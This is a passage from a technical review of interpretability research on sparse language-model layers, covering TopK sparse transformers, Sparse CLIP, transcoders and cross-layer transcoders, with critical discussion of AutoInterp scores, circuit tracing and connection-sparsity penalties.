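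Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that mixture-of-experts models routinely have 8 to 64 times the effective MLP width without a proportional increase in computation, and conclude that very sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. However, mixture-of-experts models save computation by selecting whole groups of neurons before evaluating them, whereas a layer that ranks its neurons individually has to evaluate all of them first.

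### What the neurons respond to

Korznikov and colleagues measured AutoInterp scores for the main model and three dense ones, using 100 randomly drawn neurons from each. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron based on the passages that activated it most strongly. It then classified 20 new passages per neuron, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
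|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M=4$ (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$ (same width as the sparse model) | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M=32$, $K=8$ | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Extra neurons alone do not explain the result. Widening the MLP from $M=4$ to $M=32$ without TopK raised the score by 0.06, and the intervals overlap. Adding TopK at the same width raised it by another 0.20. This is the clearest evidence so far that sparse activations make a language model's neurons easier to describe. The intervals account for the choice of 100 neurons out of about 41,000, but not for variation between training runs. The researchers scored only one of the 28 sparse models, so how the score depends on $K$ is unknown. If a model with $K=64$ scored nearly as well, most of the extra width would be unnecessary.

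The average score of 0.866 does not measure the share of neurons that are monosemantic. Suppose a neuron has a second meaning that the description misses, and that meaning accounts for five of the ten active test passages. A judge that applied the description perfectly would get the ten silent passages and the other five active ones right, for a score of 0.75. If about half the neurons were like this and the rest scored 1, the model would average about 0.866. A model with only monosemantic neurons could have the same average if the judge made enough mistakes.

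The score also depends on how the test passages are chosen. Korznikov and colleagues sampled active passages with probability proportional to activation strength, so weak activations had little influence on the score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested the effect of this choice in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary dense model. Single neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder units when only their strongest activations counted, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. The sampling method cannot explain the sparse model's whole advantage, since the dense models were tested the same way and still scored poorly. But it leaves open how interpretable the sparse neurons are when they fire weakly.

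The researchers also displayed the activations of 20 randomly chosen neurons at several strengths and judged that each neuron responds to a specific concept. One fires on loud noises, another on the moral at the end of a story, and another on the word "from" in phrases such as "tired from playing". Some neurons keep their meaning when they fire weakly, such as one that still responds to "made sure" in sentences like "From that day on, she always made sure to…" at a tenth of its maximum activation. Others become less clear. A neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something surprising, but at about a tenth of its maximum it fires on words such as "that" and "it", including in sentences that reveal nothing. These weak activations may come from a related feature that is hard to recognise, or from an unrelated one.

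### Small circuits

Monosemantic neurons are useful mainly if they help people follow a computation. Korznikov and colleagues took the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", for which the main model gives the next word "eat" a probability of 0.98. They ranked the MLP neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could produce the prediction by itself. Two ratios measure success:

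$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}.$$

Here $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability when every MLP neuron outside the set is zeroed, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability when the neurons in the set are zeroed and the others are unchanged. A perfect circuit has $F=1$ and $C=0$.

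Eleven neurons were enough for an $F$ of about 0.95 and a $C$ of 0.2, while switching off 11 random neurons left the probability almost unchanged. Neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to names and to a character being hungry, and neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, particularly "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This is stronger evidence than an AutoInterp score that the neuron represents hunger, because it shows how the neuron affects the prediction.

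They repeated the search on 15 more prompts, with a limit of 50 neurons. Of the 16 circuits, 15 reached an $F$ of 0.95, with a median size of 12 neurons. Removing a circuit did not always remove the prediction. For the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still gave the word 90 per cent of its original probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction, so a small circuit may be only one of several that are sufficient. All the prompts were also easy, with the full model giving the answer a probability of more than 80 per cent.

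Small circuits also exist in ordinary language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons control such a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The difference between 12 and 100 is weak evidence about the benefit of TopK, since the models, tasks and criteria all differ. A fair test would apply the same search to the dense TinyStories models, but Korznikov and colleagues do not report one.

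The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads are dense and stay active during the tests, so a circuit doesn't explain how the information that Jack is hungry reaches the end of the sentence. The weights are dense too, so every neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) limits these connections instead.

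### Compressing the sparse layer

If polysemantic neurons arise because a narrow layer is approximating a wide, sparse one, then compressing a layer of the Sparse Transformer should produce them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of their main model. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to match the outputs of the sparse layer, which has 8,192, using squared error and no language-modelling objective. The dense MLP reached an NMSE of 0.078, so it left about 8 per cent of the variance unexplained.

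To find out which sparse neurons correspond to which dense ones, they averaged each dense neuron's activation over all the tokens on which a given sparse neuron was active, then scaled the averages to sum to one. About 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total for a typical sparse neuron. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of a dense neuron's total. The two figures are consistent, because the sparse layer is eight times wider and $20 \times 8 = 160$. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in" after "together", and time expressions after "upon".

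These counts probably include some sparse neurons that do not share the dense one. If two sparse neurons are usually active on the same tokens, both will appear to correspond to the same dense neurons, even if only one of them is related to those neurons. The same problem affects another finding, that sparse neurons which often fire together correspond to similar sets of dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues interpret this as the dense neurons absorbing features that occur together. But the averages for two such neurons come largely from the same tokens, so they would be similar in any case. The toy models of superposition had shown the opposite, with features overlapping mainly when they never occurred together.

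The weights provide more independent evidence. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of its sparse neurons in proportion to their share and compared the result with the dense neuron's own weights. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after random shuffling. At 0.60, the average captures about 36 per cent of the dense vector's squared length, so a dense neuron is only partly a weighted mixture of sparse ones.

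The experiment shows that polysemantic neurons can arise when a narrow layer learns to copy a wide, sparse layer that learned its features from real sentences, rather than having them chosen by the experimenters. It doesn't show that the neurons of ordinary models become polysemantic in the same way, because ordinary models aren't trained to copy a sparse layer.

### Why the 2023 attempts looked worse

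Bricken and colleagues tried sparse activations in 2023, down to a single active neuron at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. Several differences could explain why the Sparse Transformer looks better.

One possible explanation is the number of active neurons. If only one neuron can be active, two features on the same token cannot each have their own neuron. For example, when a word is both a character's name and the start of a question, the layer can either represent only one of these facts or use a neuron for the combination. With eight active neurons, the layer can represent the two separately. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 2023 attempts also included less extreme forms of sparsity.

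The training text is probably more important. According to the cross-entropy argument, features share neurons whenever there are more useful features than neurons. Stories written with a young child's vocabulary contain far fewer features than general text, and the Sparse Transformer has 8,192 neurons per layer. Its neurons for "tired from playing" and for surprises after a colon suggest that it had room even for narrow patterns. On general text, features might have to share neurons in the same layer. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their small models cannot represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world. The smaller gain from SoLU at 64 layers is another reason for caution about larger models, although it has other possible explanations.

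The two groups also used different standards, so their results need not conflict. Bricken and colleagues' doubts concerned *fully* monosemantic models. A model could average 0.866 on a test that gives little weight to weak activations and still have many neurons that fall short of that standard. A more informative comparison would train the same architecture on general text and score its neurons over their whole range of activation.

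### Sparsity during training only

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson et al., 2025) also uses TinyStories, but imposes sparsity only during training. Small added networks select $k$ neurons or attention units to keep active in each layer. The model makes one prediction with only these active and another with everything active, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The researchers then remove the added networks, leaving an ordinary transformer with about 3 million parameters.

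Ferrao and colleagues report more specialised neurons and more localised circuits, with little change in performance. The finished models had larger total activations than a model trained in the usual way, which they describe as a decrease in overall sparsity. But total activation is an L1 measure, which can rise when a few neurons fire more strongly, even if no more neurons fire. The result suggests that neurons can keep some of the specialisation they acquired under a sparsity constraint after the constraint is removed. Because of the expense, the researchers tested only one of their models for how well a language model could explain its neurons.

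### A sparse residual stream

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied the constraint to the vector passed between layers rather than to the MLP neurons. After each layer except the last two, they kept the 64 largest of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 entries and set the rest to zero. This makes the model's hidden state resemble the code of a TopK SAE. The constraint is much stricter than in the Sparse Transformer, where the MLP's contribution is sparse but the residual stream stays dense.

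To make training easier, they introduced the constraint gradually. During the first fifth of training, each layer's output was

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x) \odot m(x),$$

where $f$ is a function such as ReLU and $m(x)$ is 1 for the 64 largest entries and 0 elsewhere. As $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0, the smaller entries faded out.

The models trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, which is far more varied than children's stories, and they predicted it clearly worse than dense models did. With 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the sparse model had a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better) of 14.96, compared with 11.76 for the dense model. This is a difference of about 0.24 nats in cross-entropy. A dense model of the same width with only eight layers did slightly better than the sparse model, at 14.67. The sparse models did not match the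 dense models' accuracy on every downstream task, although Takahashi and colleagues describe it as largely on par. On ARC-Easy, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 56 to 31 per cent, where guessing would give about 25. At a width of 2,048 it fell from 64 to 33 per cent. On other tests, such as predicting the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, the sparse model of width 1,024 did slightly better than the dense one.

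They measured how widely each unit's activation is spread over the vocabulary, as evidence of interpretability. The entropy of this distribution was 6 to 7 in the sparse layers, compared with mostly 8 to 9.5 in the dense model. If the entropies were calculated with natural logarithms, as the size of the vocabulary suggests, 6 to 7 is equivalent to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 different tokens. A unit that is zero on most tokens will tend to have lower entropy whether or not the remaining tokens have anything in common.

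A separate measure was meant to test whether they do. For each unit, Takahashi and colleagues took the tokens that activated it strongly, computed the similarity between the embeddings of every pair, and measured how much these similarities varied. The sparse models had lower values, about 3.0 to 3.7 compared with 4.3 to 4.4. But a set of unrelated tokens would also have a low value if all the similarities were close to zero. Neither measure establishes that the units are monosemantic.

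The interventions are more persuasive. The researchers picked a unit that responded to the word "work", added a constant to its activation at every position, and had the model continue "Once upon a time". The story turned to a power plant, a challenging project and an engine. Raising the activation of a unit for numbers produced a string of number words with hardly any grammar. The units clearly affect the subject of the text, but these examples do not show whether they affect anything else.

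When sparsity is built into the model, the same units exist throughout training, so Takahashi and colleagues could follow the "work" unit from one checkpoint to the next. During the first thousand steps it responded to "work" only in the lower layers, and later it did so in nearly all of them. This would have been difficult with SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint, because their units need not match.

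### Sparse image and text representations

The best performance under strong sparsity comes from a version of CLIP, a model that learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors but does not generate text. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) widened the last step of the network from 768 to 55,296 numbers and put a ReLU after it. They used no L1 penalty or limit on the number of active units, and they left the network's MLP layers unchanged.

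The training objective makes such a vector sparse. It rewards high similarity between an image and its own caption and low similarity to other captions. When all entries are zero or positive, two vectors can have a similarity of zero only if they share no active units, so unrelated images and captions have to use different units. In small trial runs, extra width improved accuracy only with the ReLU, and every unit remained active without it.

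ReLU alone also gave better accuracy in these trials than TopK with 512 active units or an L1 penalty. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the other two methods sharply cutting the number of active units from the start of training, while ReLU let sparsity develop gradually. Takahashi and colleagues followed the same idea by introducing TopK gradually. The Sparse Transformer applied its full limit from the beginning, so it might have reached a lower loss if the limit had been phased in.

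In the full-size model, 0.66 per cent of the units were active on average, and accuracy across six image-classification tests was 75.6 per cent, compared with 75.1 per cent for the dense model. A sparser version, with 0.47 per cent active, matched the dense model's accuracy. Both sparse models were worse than the dense model at finding the right image for a caption. The sparser version ranked the right image first for 41.8 per cent of captions, compared with 45.5 per cent for the dense model, possibly because the few active units mostly describe the main subject of an image. The wider last step also gives the image network 14 per cent more parameters, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the good accuracy comes from sparsity or from these extra parameters.

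The researchers measured interpretability by the average similarity between the images that activate the same unit, as judged by an ordinary CLIP model. On the ImageNet photo collection, the sparser version scored 0.559, compared with 0.521 for the better of two published SAEs for CLIP and a baseline of 0.485 for the whole collection. Its units therefore group images somewhat more coherently than SAE units do, but the measure doesn't test whether a unit has only one meaning. The researchers also examined the images and words that most strongly activate some of the units. One unit responds to both the dog rose and rose hips, the plant's fruit, but early in training it responded to red fruits and an assortment of animals. Another responded first to goatee beards, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham. A label that fits a unit at one point in training may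 therefore be wrong later.

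## Copying a trained MLP into a wider sparse one

To explain a model that people already use, researchers can train a replacement for one of its MLP layers. This takes far less computation than training a new language model. Training the replacement on squared error also removes one incentive for a unit to have several meanings.

### Recording, training and inserting

Researchers first run the trained model on ordinary text with its weights frozen. At each token, they record the vector $x$ that enters the chosen MLP layer and the vector $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ that leaves it. These pairs are the training data for the copy. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda use a copy with one wide hidden layer, the transcoder:

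$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$ of unit $i$, which determines how strongly the unit activates. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which the unit adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts only the transcoder's weights and biases, to minimise

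$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1 .$$

The researchers then replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and measure the replacement loss. They also measure the loss when the layer always gives its average output, because a transcoder that does no better than this constant output has learned nothing useful about the layer.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda gave each transcoder 32 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. For GPT2-small, a model with about 120 million parameters, that is 24,576 units, compared with 3,072 neurons in the original layer. Training on 60 million tokens of web text took between half an hour and three and a half hours on one GPU, depending on the model.

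### The difference from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE trained on the layer's output receives $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ and only has to reproduce it. The transcoder's task is harder because it receives $x$ and has to compute $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$.

In return, it describes the computation. Suppose researchers train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, and want to know how a unit for Polish surnames in the first affects some unit in the second. The effect has to pass through the original neurons. Take one ReLU neuron whose input is $2z + r - 3$, where $z$ is the surname unit's activation and $r$ is the contribution of everything else on that token. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1 if $r = 2$, but leaves it at 0 if $r = 0$.

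A measurement on one input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later unit, or whether Polish surnames always do. A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons with units that each read directly from the layer's input and write directly to its output.

### An early attempt on TinyStories

A wide copy can reach a low squared error without being any easier to interpret than the original, by reproducing each of the original neurons and leaving its spare units unused. The sparsity penalty is the only thing that discourages this.

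This problem appeared in an early experiment that copied the second MLP layer of a two-layer TinyStories model into a ReLU layer with 16,384 neurons, four times as many as the original. After 4 billion tokens of training, 29 per cent of the new neurons closely matched the output direction of an original neuron (cosine similarity above 0.8), or roughly one near-copy per original neuron. These near-copies fired often and were no easier to interpret than the originals. The other new neurons fired more rarely, and many had a recognisable meaning. For example, one responded to the word "important" in passages about learning a valuable lesson.

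Imitators were hard to identify from their input weights, because a copied neuron can behave almost exactly like the original even when those weights look different. The input weights of an imitator and its original had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15, yet the activations of one such pair had a correlation of 0.99.

Most of the copy's accuracy came from the imitators. Even with the weakest penalty, its reconstruction error was 3.30, compared with 1.08 for an SAE with the same number of units. Stronger penalties raised the copy's error. Up to a point, they also let the sparse neurons reproduce more of the layer's output without the imitators, but beyond that point neurons began to die and the sparse neurons reproduced less. The SAE's units also seemed more monosemantic in a hand rating of the first 50 units of each network. The comparison of reconstruction errors favours the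 SAE because it receives the activations it has to reproduce, but this advantage does not explain its better hand rating.

Noa Nabeshima replied that sparse MLPs were not a dead end and probably just needed a higher penalty. Nabeshima had trained 20,000-neuron copies of each MLP layer in a four-layer TinyStories model, at several penalty strengths. Outside the first layer, imitators were clearly present at the weaker penalties and almost disappeared at the strongest. At the two strongest settings, nearly all the neurons that still fired seemed interpretable.

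To measure the damage, Nabeshima calculated the share of the loss that each copy recovers:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{copy}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the layer outputs only zeros. The original loss was 1.13, and the strongest penalty gave these results:

| Layer | Loss with zeros | Loss with sparse copy | Share recovered |
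|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.72 | 1.24 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.18 | 93% |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.21 | 81% |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.26 | 86% |

The percentages depend heavily on how much removing each layer raises the loss. The copy of layer 0 raises the loss by 0.11, more than the copy of layer 2 does (0.08). It still recovers the largest share, but only because the model performs very poorly without layer 0.

These results make it plausible that the first experiment's penalty was too weak. But the two models differ, and in the first one a stronger penalty had also killed neurons. Nabeshima also suspected that neurons in TinyStories models are more often interpretable than neurons in other models.

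### Transcoders on general text

Dunefsky and colleagues moved to GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which were trained on general text. To test interpretability, they took 50 random units from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input. They chose the input so that both encoders, which alone determine the units' activations, would read the same vectors. The two networks were closely matched in sparsity, with an average of 44 and 48 active units per token, and in the loss they caused. A rater saw the text that most strongly activated each unit, without knowing which network the unit came from.

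| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but tied to a single token in any context | 6 | 16 |

A difference of three interpretable units out of 50 could easily be chance. The difference in the last row is larger, with 16 of the SAE's 38 interpretable units simply detecting a particular token, compared with 6 of the transcoder's 41. More of the transcoder's units depended on context, as one might expect from a network that has to predict what the layer computes. But these are one rater's judgements of one layer, based on strong activations.

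They also trained transcoders and SAEs on all three models with a range of sparsity penalties and compared the loss at each level of sparsity. The SAEs reconstructed the layer's output, so both networks replaced the same vector. The transcoders did at least as well as the SAEs in every model, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have closed the gap.

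### Tracing a connection between two units

The main benefit of transcoders is a simple rule for how much one unit contributes to another. Take a unit in a later MLP layer with encoder vector $e'$ and bias $b'$. If one leaves out normalisation, its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(e' \cdot h + b')$, where $h$ is the residual stream at that token. Since $h$ is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, $e' \cdot h$ is the sum of their separate contributions. An earlier MLP layer contributes $e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. If its transcoder is accurate,

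$$e' \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) \;\approx\; e' \cdot \mathrm{TC}(x) \;=\; \sum_j z_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot e') + e' \cdot b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Unit $j$ of the earlier transcoder therefore contributes

$$\underbrace{z_j(x)}_{\text{depends on the text}} \times \underbrace{(d_j \cdot e')}_{\text{fixed after training}} .$$

The second factor is the strength of the connection, and anyone who has the weights can calculate it without running the model.

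For example, let the later unit have the encoder vector $e' = (2, 1, -1)$, and let two earlier units have the decoder vectors $d_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The connection strengths are

$$d_1 \cdot e' = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, \qquad d_2 \cdot e' = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2 .$$

Suppose the rest of the model contributes 0.5 and the biases together contribute −1.5. The table shows two tokens on which the earlier units have different activations.

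| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: activation × strength | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Unit 2: activation × strength | 5 × (−0.2) = −1 | 5 × (−0.2) = −1 |
| Rest of the model and biases | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | −1 |
| Activation of the later unit | 4 | 0 |

The strengths of 2 and −0.2 are the same on both tokens, and only the activations change. On token B, unit 1 still adds a positive amount to the later unit's input, but the total is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. The rule therefore accounts for the input to the later unit's ReLU, which equals the unit's activation only when the unit is active.

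Real models add two complications. A normalisation step before each layer rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the text, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as multiplication by a constant that they measure on each input. A unit can also influence a later one at another position through an attention head. If the head's attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$ is $A_{t,s}$ and its OV part is the matrix $W_{OV}$, the contribution is

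$$A_{t,s}\; z_j(x_s)\; \big(e' \cdot W_{OV}\, d_j\big).$$

The last factor is again fixed after training. The method takes the attention weight, which depends on the text, as given, so it can trace what a head copied but not explain why it attended to that position.

To find a circuit, the researchers start from a unit of interest, calculate the contributions of everything before it, keep the largest, and repeat from each of those. They can also multiply a unit's encoder vector by the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary to see which tokens activate it directly. For one unit in the first layer of GPT2-small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

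They tested whether this is enough to work out a unit's meaning without reading any text that activates it. For a unit in the ninth layer of GPT2-small, the search led back to earlier units for semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973 and an opening bracket. They guessed that the unit responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that most strongly activated it did include such semicolons, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

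A second case study tested whether transcoders describe a known computation with fewer parts than neurons do. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small tends to predict a two-digit number above 37, and MLP layer 10 is important for this. The researchers ranked the layer's neurons and the transcoder's units by how much their activations varied over 100 such prompts, and kept only the top $k$. For $k$ below 24, the transcoder's units preserved the behaviour better than the neurons did. Adding the 24th unit, which raised the probability of all years about equally, made performance drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not completely recover the original model's performance, so it leaves out part of what the layer does.

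### Adding a linear path

When only $K$ of a transcoder's units are active, a small change in the input can move the output only along the $K$ decoder vectors of those units. The transcoder therefore acts locally as a linear map of rank at most $K$. The original layer can respond along many more directions because many of its neurons are active at once.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a dense linear path alongside the sparse units. Their skip transcoder computes

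$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2 .$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can represent the nearly linear part of the layer, which leaves the sparse units to represent the rest. At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the layer's average output, so the copy initially gives that same output for every input.

They compared SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 units, of which 32 were active at a time. They used two versions of the AutoInterp score, detection and fuzzing. Detection tests predictions of which passages activate a unit, and fuzzing tests judgements of whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on either.

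| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Rise in cross-entropy | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The skip path mainly reduces the damage to the model's predictions, since the transcoder was almost as interpretable without it. In three larger models, skip transcoders were also more interpretable than SAEs and increased cross-entropy less. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, they had a fuzzing score of 84.6 per cent, compared with 80.5 for SAEs, and increased cross-entropy by 0.53 per cent, compared with 1.60. The test passages came from ten levels of activation, from weak to strong, and the descriptions of transcoder units stayed accurate at weaker activations than those of SAE units. This is better evidence that the units are monosemantic than a test on the strongest activations alone.

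On Pythia-160M the plain transcoder did more damage than the SAE, although Dunefsky and colleagues had found transcoders at least as good. The gap was even wider with 64 active units, at 1.46 per cent for the transcoder and 0.79 per cent for the SAE. A transcoder with more active units should do less damage than one with fewer, so differences between training runs may partly explain these results.

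Part of the transcoders' ten-point advantage in interpretability may also come from the layer's input being easier to describe than its output. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders, which take the layer's input, with SAEs that take its output. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave both the input, they found almost the same number of interpretable units in each.

Researchers can still trace connections through the skip path. An earlier unit with decoder vector $d_j$ contributes $z_j\,(e' \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\,d_j)$ through it, which is again the product of an activation and a fixed strength. But the path has no sparse units that someone could label, and Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to later work. The path also does not help with absorption, which was about as common in both kinds of transcoder as in SAEs, although the measurements were noisy.

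### Units that write to several layers

Copying each layer separately misses features that several consecutive MLP layers build up together. It also leads to repetitive circuits when one layer after another amplifies the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, the activations and the reconstructed output are

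$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

They train all layers together. The objective adds the squared errors of the layers to the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all the unit's decoder vectors joined together and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very strong activation costs hardly more than a moderate one, so the penalty is closer to a count of active units than L1 is. Including the decoder's length closes the rescaling loophole of a plain L1 penalty.

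The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. One with 30 million units for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Predictions changed partly because each layer receives the accumulated errors of the layers before it.

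Cross-layer transcoders did better than separate transcoders for each layer on reconstruction, sparsity and AutoInterp measures. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the circuits the two produce, using single prompts as illustrations. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the input tokens to the prediction had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with separate transcoders. On a similar prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen units, while the cross-layer version needed only units in the first layer. On another prompt, 61 per cent of the influence on the output came from the input tokens in the cross-layer circuit, compared with 37 per cent for separate transcoders. The rest came from reconstruction errors, which the circuit can't explain.

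Shorter circuits are easier to read, but the original model may have used a longer chain of steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which the sparsity penalty can favor replacing a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

The extra decoder vectors take a lot of compute to train. In a model with $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder has about $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as separate transcoders with the same number of units, or nine times as many for 18 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million units on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million units on the nine-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours. But a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer units for the same performance, and they found that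 with equal training compute it did as well as separate transcoders or better, depending on the measure.

Researchers still use separate transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, applied them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in what they call the largest study of feature circuits in open models. When the 14-billion-parameter model completed "Someone who handles financial records is", units for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article "an". When the correct article was "an", setting such planning units to zero made it less likely.

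The fixed connection strengths are less informative than the attribution rule suggests. They measure the effect one unit would have on another if it were active, but the two may never be active in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the strengths hard to understand, partly because of interference, where two units have a large $d_j \cdot e'$ without taking part in any common computation. They could read the connections for two-digit addition after keeping only the units active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. For example, units for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into units for answers ending in 5.

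### Penalising the connections

Since monosemantic units alone do not make a circuit readable, some researchers have also tried to make the connections sparse during training. One of the researchers behind the 2024 transcoders began with a finished SAE for the MLP layer's output. To the transcoder's usual objective, the researcher added a penalty on the connection strengths between the transcoder's units and the SAE's:

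$$\mu\,\big\|W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{SAE}}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{TC}}\big\|_1 .$$

Each entry of this matrix product is the dot product of an SAE unit's encoder vector and a transcoder unit's decoder vector. Many transcoder units were polysemantic, and the pattern of connections looked strange. The researcher set the idea aside but did not rule out that some changes might make it work.

Geometry may be part of the problem. In GPT2-small these vectors have 768 dimensions, so a decoder vector can be at right angles to at most 767 linearly independent encoder vectors. If an SAE has 24,576 units whose encoder vectors point in generic directions, at least 23,809 of the connections from each transcoder unit are non-zero. The penalty can shrink these connections but can't make them zero. The penalty also applies to connections between units that are never active together, which have no effect on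 the model.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalised only the connections in use on each token. They kept the original MLP and trained two TopK SAEs together, one on its input and one on its output. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the activations of the two SAEs, the connection from input unit $j$ to output unit $i$ is the derivative $J_{ij} = \partial s_{y,i}/\partial s_{x,j}$, which measures how much the output unit changes when the input unit changes slightly. The matrix of these derivatives is the Jacobian. Training minimises

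$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \|y - \hat y\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

with each squared error averaged over the entries of the vector.

With 32,000 units in each SAE, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries for every token. But only $k$ units are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries matter, or 1,024 for $k = 32$. For an ordinary MLP, the chain rule gives these entries directly:

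$$J = W_{\text{enc}}^{y}\,W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}}\hat x + b)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{x},$$

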